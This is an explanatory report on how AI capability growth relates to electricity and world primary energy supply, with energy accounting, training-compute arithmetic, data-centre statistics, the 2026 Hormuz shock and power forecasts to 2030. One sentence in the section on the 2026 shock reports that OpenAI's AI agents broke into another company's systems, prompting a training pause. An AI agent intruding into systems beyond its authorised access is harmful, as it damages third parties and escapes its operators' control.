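# AI progress and energy: whether capability trends depend on growing primary energy demand, and what compute forecasts assume about electricity supply

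## How are primary energy, electricity, computing and AI capability connected?

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) runs on specialised chips that use electricity, and companies install them by the thousand in data centres. Over the past decade, developers have made AI systems more capable in large part by using more computation, which has required more electricity. Power stations generate that electricity from coal, gas, uranium, sunlight, wind or falling water. This raises the question of whether AI can keep improving at its recent pace without growth in the world's energy supply.

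Primary energy is connected to AI capability through a chain of six quantities: primary energy (energy as first taken from nature), electricity, the power that reaches the chips, computation, effective compute (computation adjusted for better methods), and capability as researchers measure it. Each quantity converts into the next at some rate, and engineers can improve most of these rates. When a rate improves, the quantities after it can grow even if those before it do not.

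### Energy and power

Power is the rate at which energy is supplied or used. Energy is measured in joules and power in watts, where one watt is one joule per second. Electricity companies usually measure energy in watt-hours. A watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. A constant supply of one gigawatt delivers 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) in a year.

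World energy totals are measured in a larger unit, the exajoule (EJ), which is 10^18 joules or about 278 TWh. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), which the oil company bp used to publish, puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at 600.31 EJ. That averages about 19,000 GW over the year.

Reports about data centres usually give figures in watts, and these usually refer to capacity, the most power a site is designed to draw. *Understanding the energy-AI nexus*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics, gives a typical capacity of 10 to 25 megawatts (MW, millions of watts) for a conventional data centre and says that one built mainly for AI may have 100 MW or more. The average draw is lower. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research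 body, and the AI research group Epoch AI, cautions that a site with a 100 MW peak will probably not draw that much around the clock.

Converting gigawatts into terawatt-hours requires an assumption about average load. Epoch AI estimates that powering all the AI chips that the major manufacturers had sold as of 2025 would take about 30 GW. It multiplied the number of chips by their rated power, then by 2.5 to account for everything else in the building. At full load for a year, this equipment would use 263 TWh, but at an average load of 60% it would use 158 TWh. The 60% is only an example, and the 30 GW estimate does not establish the actual average load.

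### Counting primary energy

A gas plant burns fuel and turns only part of the heat into electricity, while a solar panel generates electricity without burning fuel. To combine the two in a single primary energy total, statisticians have to decide how much primary energy to count for the solar electricity, and their choice changes that figure by a factor of two or three.

The Energy Institute and the IEA now use total energy supply, which is the energy a country needs to meet its final demand, calculated as what it produces or imports minus what it exports or stores. Statisticians count each source at the first point where it becomes something people can sell. They count coal, oil and gas by the heat content of the fuel. They count nuclear power by the heat of the reactor, which they estimate by assuming that 33% of it becomes electricity. They count wind, hydropower and solar panels by the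 electricity generated, so the accounts exclude the energy of the wind or sunlight itself.

*How primary energy is measured has changed across our charts* (Ritchie and Rosado, 2026) gives average efficiencies of 32% for coal plants and 45% for gas plants. Together with the Energy Institute's conventions for the other sources, these figures show how much one terawatt-hour of electricity adds to total energy supply.

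| Source of 1 TWh of electricity | Share of counted input that becomes electricity | Addition to total energy supply |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels, wind, hydro | 100% | 1.0 TWh |
| Gas | 45% | 2.2 TWh |
| Nuclear | 33% | 3.0 TWh |
| Coal | 32% | 3.1 TWh |

A terawatt-hour of electricity from gas therefore counts as more than twice as much primary energy as a terawatt-hour from solar panels, though a data centre can do the same work with either. The gap is partly physical, because a gas plant wastes more than half of its heat, and partly a result of accounting, because the statistics include that waste but leave out the sunlight that a solar panel fails to capture.

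Until 2025, the Energy Institute calculated primary energy using a substitution method, which estimated how much fossil fuel would have been needed to generate the same electricity. Ritchie and Rosado explain that this meant dividing solar output by a typical plant efficiency of about 40%, so 100 TWh of solar electricity was recorded as 250 TWh. The Energy Institute then adopted the approach used by the IEA and the European Union's statistical office. It recalculated the whole historical series, so older and newer publications can show different primary energy for the same year. The total also covers only commercially traded fuels, which excludes firewood that households gather themselves.

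If a group of data centres switched from coal power to solar, they could triple their electricity use with almost no change in their contribution to total energy supply.

### From the power line to the chip

Only part of the electricity that enters a data centre reaches the AI chips. Epoch AI calculated this share at peak operation for a recent generation of equipment from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. The rest of the server, including ordinary processors and the links between chips, multiplies the chips' power requirement by 1.53. Network switches and management computers outside the servers multiply it by a further 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses by 1.4. The combined factor is 2.44, so about 41% of the site's power goes to the AI chips.

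Those factors imply that servers as a whole take about 63% of the power, close to the average of around 60% for modern data centres in the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. The share that goes to cooling varies widely between sites. The IEA puts it at about 7% of consumption in an efficient data centre of the largest kind and over 30% in a less efficient one that a company runs for its own use.

### From power to computation

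Computer scientists count computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations: single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. Training an AI model means adjusting its internal numbers over and over so that it gets better at predicting a vast body of data, and the total FLOP spent on this is the model's training compute. A simple identity ties that total to electricity:

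**training compute = power × hardware energy efficiency in use × duration**

Multiplying power in watts (joules per second) by efficiency in FLOP per joule and duration in seconds gives FLOP. The efficiency must be the efficiency in use, which accounts for cooling and other overheads and for the time chips spend waiting for data or for one another.

A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips serves as an example. The H100 began shipping in late 2022 and its successors do more work per joule, but its peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second keeps the arithmetic simple. The example assumes that each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts (kW) including cooling, that the run lasts 100 days, and that the chips operate at 35% of their peak speed.

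- Power: 100,000 × 1.4 kW = 140 MW.
- Electricity: 140 MW × 2,400 hours = 336 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 0.336 TWh.
- Speed: 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per second.
- Training compute: 3.5 × 10^19 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

Dividing the computation by the electricity gives about 2.5 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. The chip's rated peak, at 700 watts, is more than five times that. The actual figure is lower because half of the power goes to things other than the chip, and the chip runs at about a third of its peak speed.

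These assumptions are close to a real case. According to EPRI, xAI trained its Grok 3 model with roughly 4 × 10^26 FLOP on at least 100,000 H100s at a site with a peak capacity of around 150 MW. The site, Colossus, later doubled to 200,000 chips, and Epoch AI lists it at 280 MW, which is again 1.4 kW per chip. Using the overhead factor of 2.44 for newer equipment would raise the power to 1.7 kW per chip and the electricity to about 410 GWh. The 35% is a working assumption, and the computation changes in proportion to it.

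Joule for joule, 336 GWh is about two millionths of the world's total energy supply in 2025. If gas plants of average efficiency generated all of it, the fuel they burned would be four and a half millionths of that supply, and coal plants would burn about six millionths. Comparisons with household electricity use can mislead because they leave out other energy. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts an average American household's electricity use at around 29 kilowatt-hours a day, so the run would match the yearly electricity use of some 32,000 households. But it would match the yearly total energy use of only about 4,500 Americans, which includes fuel for cars, factories and power stations.

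The identity also shows the difference between a shortage of power and a shortage of energy. A developer with only 70 MW could train the same model on half as many chips in 200 days, and would still use 336 GWh of electricity. But the identity can't predict how developers will behave. As EPRI points out, a more efficient chip might reduce the power a developer needs, or the developer might use the power it already has to train a larger model.

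### Training is not the whole bill

Each answer a trained model gives takes further computation, called inference. Ostrovsky estimates that a typical chatbot response takes somewhat over 10^14 FLOP, and that a short exchange with a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours of electricity, including a share of the electricity used to develop the model. At 10^14 FLOP each, three trillion responses would take as much computation as the training run in the worked example. That is 3,000 responses for each of a billion people, roughly the number who used ChatGPT weekly in June 2026. AI agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing software, use substantially more computation per request.

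Research also takes a large share. Developers go through many experiments and abandoned attempts before the training run that produces the final version of a model. At the three developers for which Ostrovsky gives figures (OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai), final runs made up less than a quarter of spending on computation for research and development. Epoch AI judged that the AI industry's power use in 2025 was split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. An estimate of the electricity needed for AI progress would therefore be far too low if it counted only the final training run.

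### From computation to capability

The links described so far follow from physics and accounting, but the link from computation to capability is an observed pattern. Researchers have found that models improve fairly predictably as training compute increases, over many orders of magnitude. These patterns, called scaling laws, are not guaranteed to continue, although EPRI saw little evidence of a plateau in 2025.

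Better methods also let developers reach a given level of capability with less computation. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical FLOP by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. If today's methods need a third as much computation as the base year's methods for the same result, a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP counts as 9 × 10^26 of effective compute. The extra 6 × 10^26 requires no additional electricity. One example in EPRI's paper is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B on standard tests with around a tenth of the training compute and a power draw of about 3 MW.

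Capability itself has no natural unit, so researchers have built measures of it. Two are in wide use.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate this, METR gives the model a range of tasks, mostly in software, establishes how long each takes a skilled person, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. A time horizon of two hours means the model has even odds on a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes. METR also reports a stricter version at 80% success, which gives much shorter times.

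The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A statistical model assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each AI model an ability, so researchers can compare AI models that never took the same tests. Because the scale's zero point and unit size are conventions, a 10% higher score does not mean that a model is 10% more capable, but researchers can still track how many points the best score gains each year. Time horizons are measured in hours and can double, but a doubled horizon does not mean doubled intelligence. A capability trend therefore continues when the index gains points at its usual rate or the horizon doubles on its usual schedule. Neither a point on the index nor a doubling of the horizon corresponds to a fixed amount of energy.

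### Three claims about AI and energy

People who say that AI depends on energy may mean any of three things:

1. AI needs electricity.
2. AI progress needs more electricity each year.
3. AI progress needs the world's total primary energy to grow.

AI needs electricity, but this alone doesn't mean it needs a growing supply. The 140 MW cluster could train a 3 × 10^26 FLOP model three times a year for as long as its chips lasted, and with newer chips the same 140 MW would train larger models.

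AI progress requires more electrical power each year only if the computation it needs grows faster than the combined gains from more efficient hardware and longer training runs. So far it has, but slower growth in computation or faster gains in efficiency could change that.

The claim about total primary energy is the strongest, and it does not follow from the other two. Data centres could use more electricity every year while total primary energy supply stayed flat, if other users needed less or if solar and wind replaced plants that waste most of their fuel. Evans and Nam (2026), in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*, note that about two-thirds of all primary energy is lost before it does anything useful, and they quote the Energy Institute's expectation that primary energy demand will fall as the energy system electrifies. AI would require growth in the total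 only if its demand exceeded what these savings and substitutions could free up. Even at full load all year, the 30 GW of chips sold as of 2025 would use electricity equal to only 0.16% of the world's total energy supply. Generating all of that electricity from gas would take about 0.35%.

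## Has AI progress moved with the world's energy use so far?

World energy use and AI capability have both risen over the past decade, but at very different speeds. Energy supply grows by one or two per cent in an ordinary year, and that rate did not increase as AI improved. Data centres' electricity use has grown much faster, but it is still so small a share of world energy supply that excluding it would barely change the total.

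### Growth in primary energy since 1950

According to the 75th edition of the Energy Institute's review, world energy demand has grown six-fold since about 1950, or about 2.4% a year on average. The world economy grew 14-fold over the same period, or about 3.6% a year, so a unit of economic output now takes less than half the energy it did then.

Growth since 1990 has mostly been slower than that long-run average. The exception is the 2000s, when Asian industry was expanding quickly.

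| Period | Growth in world energy use, per year |
|---|---|
| About 1950 to 2025 | 2.4% |
| 1990–2000 | 1.3% |
| 2000–2010 | 2.4% |
| 2010–2019 | 1.5% |
| 2020 | about −4% |
| 2021 | about +5% |
| 2013–2023 | 1.3% |
| 2024 | 2.2% |
| 2025 | 1.3% or 1.7% |

The rates for 1990 to 2021 come from rounded world totals, so the averages could be off by a tenth of a percentage point. Those for 2013–2023 and 2024 come from the IEA's *Energy demand accelerates, with electricity leading the way*. For 2025, the Energy Institute reports growth of 1.7%, while the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026) gives 1.3%, slightly below the IEA's average of 1.4% for the previous decade. The two bodies don't cover exactly the same fuels, which may explain part of the gap.

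Modern AI progressed rapidly during a decade when energy use grew fairly slowly. The jump in 2021 was a rebound from the pandemic. Growth was also above average in 2024, which the IEA attributes partly to extreme weather. It attributes the 2025 slowdown to weaker economic growth, less extreme temperatures in some regions and the spread of more efficient technology.

### Growth rates in 2025

Electricity demand grew faster than energy supply in 2025, and data-centre demand grew faster still. According to the IEA, data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and consumption at AI-focused data centres rose by 50%.

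| Quantity | Growth in 2025 | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy supply | 1.7% | 41 years |
| Electricity demand | 3% | 23 years |
| Electricity used by all data centres | 17% | 4.4 years |
| Electricity used by AI-focused data centres | 50% | 1.7 years |

Use of AI grew even faster. According to the IEA, the major model providers reported that their active users tripled and their revenue grew fivefold in about a year.

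AI explains little of the gap between the first two rows. A News (2026), citing the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, reports that electricity demand has grown twice as fast as overall energy demand since 2019. The causes include industrial motors, air conditioners, electric vehicles and heat pumps as well as data centres. Evans and Nam cite separate data in which the electrification of industry, heating and transport contributes far more to growth than data centres do.

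Low-carbon sources met all of the growth in electricity demand in 2025, and the world's fossil-fuel power stations generated about as much as in 2024. This helps explain why electricity grew by 3% while total energy supply grew by only 1.7%, since a unit of electricity from solar adds about a third as much to the primary energy total as a unit from coal.

### Data centres' share of world energy

Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, or 1.75 EJ (at 278 TWh per exajoule). This was 0.29% of the world's total energy supply of 600 EJ that year.

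That figure counts the electricity but not the fuel that power stations burned to make it. If gas plants of average efficiency (45%) had generated all of the electricity, they would have burned 3.9 EJ of fuel, or 0.65% of world energy supply. Coal plants at 32% efficiency would have burned 5.5 EJ, or 0.9%. The world's actual mix of power stations gives a result close to the gas figure, because its coal plants roughly offset its wind, solar and hydropower.

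Data centres' share of the year's growth in energy supply can be estimated in the same way. Their electricity use rose 17% to 485 TWh, which implies about 415 TWh in 2024 and an increase of about 70 TWh, or 0.25 EJ. Total energy supply rose by 10 EJ, so data centres accounted for 2.5% of the rise, or just under 6% if gas plants supplied all the extra electricity.

These totals cover every kind of data centre, including those that stream video or run company payrolls. The IEA's two growth rates give a rough upper limit for the AI part. If electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by half and accounted for the whole 70 TWh increase, it would have been about 140 TWh in 2024 and 210 TWh in 2025. It could have been higher only if other data centres had cut their consumption. The 2025 limit of 210 TWh is 0.76 EJ, or 0.13% of world energy supply. Some AI also runs in ordinary data centres,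 so AI's total could be higher, but it is unlikely to be several times higher.

Sources disagree about how much electricity data centres use in total. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) puts world electricity consumption in 2025 at 28,600 TWh, so the IEA's figure of 485 TWh for data centres is 1.7% of the total. The Energy Institute's review puts data centres at 788 TWh, more than 60% higher, even though the 2% share that Evans and Nam report from it looks like 1.7% rounded up.

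Dividing 788 TWh by the IEA's world total gives 2.8%. But the Energy Institute counts electricity generation, which is larger than consumption because it includes power-line losses and the electricity power stations use themselves. Evans and Nam give the year's rise in generation as 940 TWh, or 3%, which implies a total of roughly 32,000 TWh and a data-centre share of about 2.4%. The published figure of 2% therefore rounds the share down quite a lot.

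| | IEA | Energy Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre electricity, 2025 | 485 TWh | 788 TWh |
| Rise since 2024 | 70 TWh (17%) | 130 TWh (20%) |
| Share of world electricity | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| Share of the year's rise in electricity | about 8% | about 14% |
| Share of total energy supply, electricity only | 0.29% | 0.47% |
| Share of total energy supply, if all from gas | 0.65% | 1.05% |
| Share of the year's rise in energy supply, electricity only | 2.5% | 4.7% |

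The two organisations probably count different sets of facilities. The IEA's lower figure is more useful here because the IEA also tracks AI-focused data centres separately. But the choice of figure makes little difference to the comparison with primary energy. Even using the higher figure and assuming that gas plants supplied all the electricity, data centres of every kind used only about 1% of the world's energy.

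### Capability over the same years

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 125.8 in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI puts OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, at 142.3. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and puts the recent pace at 14 or 15 points a year.

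Time horizons have grown even more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 50% time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, a roughly 60-fold increase in under two and a half years. Based on IEA figures, world energy use rose by about 3.5% between 2023 and 2025.

METR calculated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. Two months later it corrected its method, lowering the values for recent models by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, later put the doubling time of METR's stricter 80% horizon at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). At that slower pace, the horizon still grows about seven-fold in a year.

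The most recent time horizon estimates are less reliable. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks long enough to find where these models start to fail. So the time horizon can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down after the spring of 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index still can, because it draws on many benchmarks and Epoch AI can add harder ones.

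### Why two rising curves prove little

Any two quantities that rise steadily will correlate over time, even if they are unrelated. World energy supply and the best AI model's score have both risen, so a chart of one against the other would show a strong correlation. Average life expectancy would correlate with energy supply just as well, since it rose from 47 to 74 years over the Energy Institute's 75-year period.

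A fairer test is whether AI progress slows when growth in primary energy slows, as we would expect if progress depended on that growth. Energy growth fell from 2.2% in 2024 to 1.3% in 2025 on the IEA's figures, while the Epoch index kept rising at about its usual rate. This counts against a close year-by-year link, but it is only one comparison. Statistical methods couldn't show much more, because there are so few years of capability data and training runs begin long before a model's release.

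A hot summer in Asia can also hide the whole effect of AI on world energy use. The IEA estimates that extreme weather added 0.3 percentage points to energy growth in 2024. That is about 1.8 EJ, as much as the electricity that all the world's data centres used in 2025, and about seven times the increase in their use that year.

Even a real correlation between AI progress and energy use would not show that AI progress depends on energy growth. Economic growth could drive both, since it raises energy use and funds AI investment. AI can also raise energy use, as it likely did in the United States in 2025. The IEA reports that US energy demand grew that year at its second-highest rate this century, excluding recoveries from recessions, and names data centres as one cause alongside industry and a cold winter.

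In China, the other country with a leading AI industry, energy demand growth dropped sharply to 1.7% in the same year. The IEA attributes this to renewables displacing coal, which is less efficient, and to broader improvements in energy efficiency. China's electricity demand still grew by 5.2%, so AI developers there had a growing supply of electricity to draw on while the country's primary energy growth slowed.

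### The energy shock of 2026

In late February 2026, war between Iran and the US and Israel closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Persian Gulf. About a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas (LNG) normally passes through it (Khaleej Times, *Energy-security response to Iran war could cut oil demand by 4%*, 2026). The IEA called the result the largest energy supply shock on record. The closure is a partial natural experiment on AI and energy, because it cut the supply of primary energy for reasons unrelated to AI.

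By November the world had lost 2.8 billion barrels of oil and 60 billion cubic metres of gas from the Gulf, according to A News. A barrel of oil holds about 6.1 gigajoules (billion joules) and a cubic metre of gas about 36 megajoules (million joules), so the loss was roughly 19 exajoules (EJ). That is about 3% of a year's world energy supply and eleven times the electricity that data centres used in 2025.

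Other producers and stored oil made up part of the loss. According to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026), world oil output from March to September still averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, and by October the shortfall had narrowed to 2.9 million. In March the IEA coordinated the release of 400 million barrels from emergency stocks, according to Boston 25 News' *There is no going back 'to the way it was before'*. The world's observed oil stocks had fallen by 462 million barrels between the start of the war and the end of October, according to Trend's *IEA forecasts global oil demand rise by 2 million barrels in 2027* (2026).

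Consumption fell too. WAM's *World oil demand forecast to fall by 2.7 mb/d in 2026* (2026) reports an IEA forecast that demand will fall by 2.7 million barrels a day in 2026, to 102.3 million. Over a year, that drop equals about 6 EJ of oil, or 1% of world energy supply. Full statistics for 2026 will not appear until 2027, but energy supply from all sources grew by only 10 EJ in 2025, so losing 6 EJ of oil and some gas may have left total supply barely growing.

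Although oil demand fell, the IEA's mid-year forecast has world electricity demand growing by 3.6% in 2026, up from 3% in 2025. That would add about 1,030 TWh, more than twice what all data centres used in 2025. The agency expects renewable generation to rise by more than 8% and gas-fired generation to stay about level. It reports that several Asian and European countries switched from gas to coal, and that new LNG plants, mainly in North America, replaced some of the lost gas supply. The IEA judged in *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* that power systems had mostly withstood the crisis so far.

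The effects varied widely by country. Average wholesale electricity prices in the second quarter were more than 30% higher than a year earlier in the European Union and Japan, but largely unchanged in the United States. Bangladesh and Pakistan, which rely on imported LNG and are far more sensitive to its price, brought in conservation measures that reduced their electricity use. A loss of primary energy can therefore lead to a loss of electricity, but in 2026 this happened mainly in countries that train few large AI models.

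AI shows little sign of having slowed down. After the war began, the IEA expected the largest technology companies to increase their capital spending by another 75% in 2026, from over $400 billion in 2025. It also found that the capacity of the most advanced AI data centres had more than tripled in 18 months, although most of that period preceded the shock. By the middle of the year, it listed data centres first among the causes of growing US electricity demand.

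Sales of computing hardware rose as well. Nvidia's revenue for the three months to 26 July was 106% higher than a year before (Fortune, 2026, *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*). The Epoch index gained 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, or about 16 points a year, slightly above its earlier pace. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks during the summer for security reasons, after its AI agents had broken into another company's systems.

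This is good evidence against the claim that AI progress needs primary energy to grow every year. The shock removed many times more energy than AI uses, but AI companies kept building because AI runs on electricity, and power stations burn very little oil. The two countries that matter most for AI were also among the better protected, because the United States produces more gas than it uses, and China generates much of its electricity from domestic coal and a growing share from solar and wind.

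For the same reason, the episode is weak evidence about what would happen if electricity itself ran short in those countries. A closer test came in 2025, when US gas prices rose by 50%. According to the Energy Institute, power companies switched from gas to coal, and US coal consumption rose by 10%. AI-focused data centres still grew quickly that year, but they did so without any fall in the electricity supply.

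Timing also limits the test. Developers trained the models they released in 2026 largely in data centres they had planned and paid for before the war, so a slowdown in construction might not show up in capability until 2027 or later. Oil stocks also softened the effects of the closure in its first months, and a longer closure would have depleted them further.

A longer crisis could also disrupt AI's financing before it disrupted its power supply. The IEA says data-centre investment has outgrown what technology companies can fund from their own balance sheets, so the pace of building is sensitive to capital markets and the wider economy. It also says that attackers have already targeted data centres in conflict zones, and that the crisis could still affect where companies build and which fuels they choose.

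## How does growth in computing become growth in power demand?

The computation used to train the largest AI models grew by a factor of 4 to 5 a year between 2018 and 2025, but the power needed grew by a factor of only about 2.2 a year. Power grew more slowly because chips became more efficient and training runs became longer.

Since training compute equals power times efficiency times duration, the growth rates are related in the same way:

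**growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in hardware efficiency × growth in run length)**

EPRI and Epoch AI based their 2025 forecast on this division. For the recent past, they used compute growth of 4 times a year, a 40% annual gain in the efficiency of leading chips, and a 26% annual increase in the length of training runs. Power demand therefore grew by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.40 × 1.26) = 2.27 a year, close to the 2.2 they found by estimating the power of each model's hardware directly.

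The inputs are less certain than this agreement suggests. Across a wider set of chips, energy efficiency improved by only 26% a year, while training runs for the ten largest models lengthened by about 50% a year. If compute grows by a factor of 4.2 a year, these figures imply that the power needed for training grows by a factor of 2.22. This is close to the earlier estimate because the two differences nearly cancel.

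GPT-4 and Grok 3 show the same pattern. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster drawing 22 MW, reportedly for 90 to 100 days. About two years later, xAI trained Grok 3 with 20 times as much computation, at a site with a capacity of about 150 MW, for perhaps 120 days. Power rose nearly 7-fold and training time by about a quarter, so computation per joule rose about 2.3-fold. Most of these figures are outside estimates, so the 2.3-fold gain is rough.

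### Why the length of training runs matters

For the same amount of computation, a longer training run draws less power but uses the same total electricity. With compute growing 4.2 times a year and efficiency 1.4 times, the electricity used by the largest run triples every year.

Training runs can't keep getting longer at the old rate of 26% a year, which would turn a 100-day run into a 400-day run in six years. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues calculated in 2022 that no run should last more than 14 or 15 months, because a competitor could start later with better chips and methods and finish at the same time with a better model. Commercial pressure probably keeps runs even shorter, since leading developers release new models every few months. The longest run EPRI found among recent large models was 180 days, for Falcon-180B.

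Once training runs stop getting longer, developers must either add power faster or accept slower growth in compute. The table shows both options, assuming efficiency improves by 40% a year.

| Annual increase in run length | Power growth needed for 4.2× compute | Compute growth if power grows 2.2× |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0× | 4.6× |
| 26% | 2.4× | 3.9× |
| 15% | 2.6× | 3.5× |
| None | 3.0× | 3.1× |

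If one developer's runs stayed the same length for five years while another's lengthened by 26% a year, the first would then need 3.2 times as much power to do the same amount of computation in its largest run. With the same power, its largest run would use about 31% as much computation.

In its main forecast, EPRI assumes that developers would mostly add power. EPRI acknowledges that they might let compute growth slow instead, so it also gives a simpler projection in which power keeps growing at its historical rate.

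### Where more efficient chips come from

The 40% rate comes from nine widely used AI chips and has a wide margin of error, from 30% to 60%. The 26% rate comes from 47 chips released between 2010 and 2023, so it is statistically more reliable but less representative of the chips that leading developers buy. Both are consistent with the longer history of computing, in which energy efficiency improved by about 55% a year from 1950 to 2000 and by about 30% a year after that.

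Smaller transistors are one source of these gains. A transistor uses energy each time it switches, in proportion to its capacitance and the square of its voltage. Shrinking it reduces the capacitance. For decades engineers could lower the voltage as well, but since the mid-2000s they have been able to lower it only slightly, so shrinking transistors now saves less energy than before.

Chip designers have also specialised their products for AI. Training consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and AI chips have dedicated circuits that multiply whole blocks at once. This saves energy because fetching a number from memory can take far more energy than multiplying it, and these circuits use each number they fetch many times.

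Lower-precision arithmetic is the third source. Most models up to 2025 used 16 bits (binary digits) to store each number during training, though DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 partly in 8-bit precision. Numbers with 8 bits are less exact, but they need smaller circuits and less data movement. In theory, switching from 16 to 8 bits doubles the computation per joule, but rounding errors can harm training and the chips may be idle more of the time. Developers can halve the number of bits only a few times before they run out.

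At the same precision, Nvidia's B200 chip runs 2.27 times as fast as the previous generation's H100 and uses 1,000 watts instead of 700, so it does about 60% more computation per joule. The two chips began shipping two years apart, so efficiency improved by roughly 25% a year. EPRI expects no physical limit to stop such improvements before 2030.

### Cooling and idle chips

There is less efficiency left to gain outside the chip. Engineers measure a data centre's overhead by dividing its total power use by the power that reaches its computing equipment. The industry average fell from 2.2 in 2010 to 1.55 in 2022. Google reports 1.1 for its data centres, so even perfect cooling and wiring would cut its consumption by only about 9%. Servers have more overhead to remove, but eliminating all of it would save only as much as two or three years of ordinary progress in chips.

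Large training runs typically achieve 30% to 40% of their chips' peak computing speed, a share called utilisation. Chips use power even while they wait for data, so raising utilisation would let a developer train the same model with fewer chips and less power. This could improve efficiency by a factor of about 2.5 at most, and EPRI found no clear trend in utilisation. Better software may raise it, but larger clusters are harder to keep busy. The forecast therefore holds both overhead and utilisation constant.

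### The forecast for 2030

EPRI and Epoch AI expected compute to keep growing at its historical rate, chips to improve slightly faster and training runs to lengthen more slowly.

| Annual growth | Past | Forecast to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2× | 4.2× (range 3.6–4.9×) |
| Hardware efficiency | 26–40% | 33–52% |
| Length of training runs | 26–50% | 10–20% |
| Power for the largest runs | 2.2× | 2.6× (range 2.2–2.9×) |

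The lower efficiency figure, 33%, is the average of the two historical rates. The higher figure adds one doubling from 8-bit arithmetic, spread over five years. With the middle values, power is multiplied each year by 4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15), or about 2.6. To get the range, the forecasters simulated many random draws of the three growth rates and kept the middle 80% of the results.

In one forecast, the largest training run would need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. All the data centres in the United States together used an average of about 20 GW in 2023.

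The result depends heavily on the starting point and the growth rate. The range of 4 to 16 GW comes from a fitted trend that was at about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025. Grok 3's site was already at 150 MW, and the same growth rates from that level would give about 8 to 31 GW. The power of the largest AI supercomputers has grown by a factor of only 1.95 a year, and at that rate an 80 MW run would reach 2.3 GW by 2030. Epoch AI cautions that the forecast does not model in detail whether anyone could supply enough power, and is most doubtful about the upper end.

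EPRI projected the power capacity of AI computing worldwide by starting from 10 GW in 2025 and applying several growth rates. Nvidia's installed computing power had been growing 2.3 times a year. Dividing that by 1.4 to account for efficiency gains gives power growth of 1.64 times a year, which leads to 120 GW in 2030. Assuming a rapid expansion of chip production gave 140 GW, while assuming investment growth of 40% or 5% a year gave 100 GW or 60 GW. EPRI's final estimate was more than 100 GW worldwide, with about half in the United States.

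### What companies have built since

Data on individual sites now allow a partial check. Epoch AI estimates the power of large AI data centres from permits, satellite images and company documents. It uses IT power, which covers the computing equipment but not the cooling. To compare sites with different chips, it converts each site's total computing power into the equivalent number of H100s.

| Date of record | Site | IT power | Computing power in H100s |
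|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 237 MW | 80,000 |
| February 2025 | xAI Colossus 1 | 278 MW | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 398 MW | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 626 MW | 470,000 |
| March 2026 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 910 MW | 690,000 |
| June 2026 | xAI Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1.1 million (projected for July) |

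By November 2026, New Carlisle was again the largest AI data center by power capacity, at about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had reached 824 MW. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

The trend fitted to these records doubles every ten months, which is a factor of 2.3 per year and near the lower end of the forecast range. Growth from the first record to New Carlisle's 1,037 MW was slightly slower, at a factor of about 2 per year. Both rates are closer to the historical rate than to the factor of 2.6 in the main forecast.

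The record for computing power has grown faster, doubling every seven months, or increasing about 3.3-fold a year. Dividing that by the 2.3-fold annual growth in electrical power implies that efficiency improved by about 43% a year, in line with the 40% for leading chips. Because both doubling times are rounded to the nearest month, the true gain could be anywhere from 26% to 63% a year.

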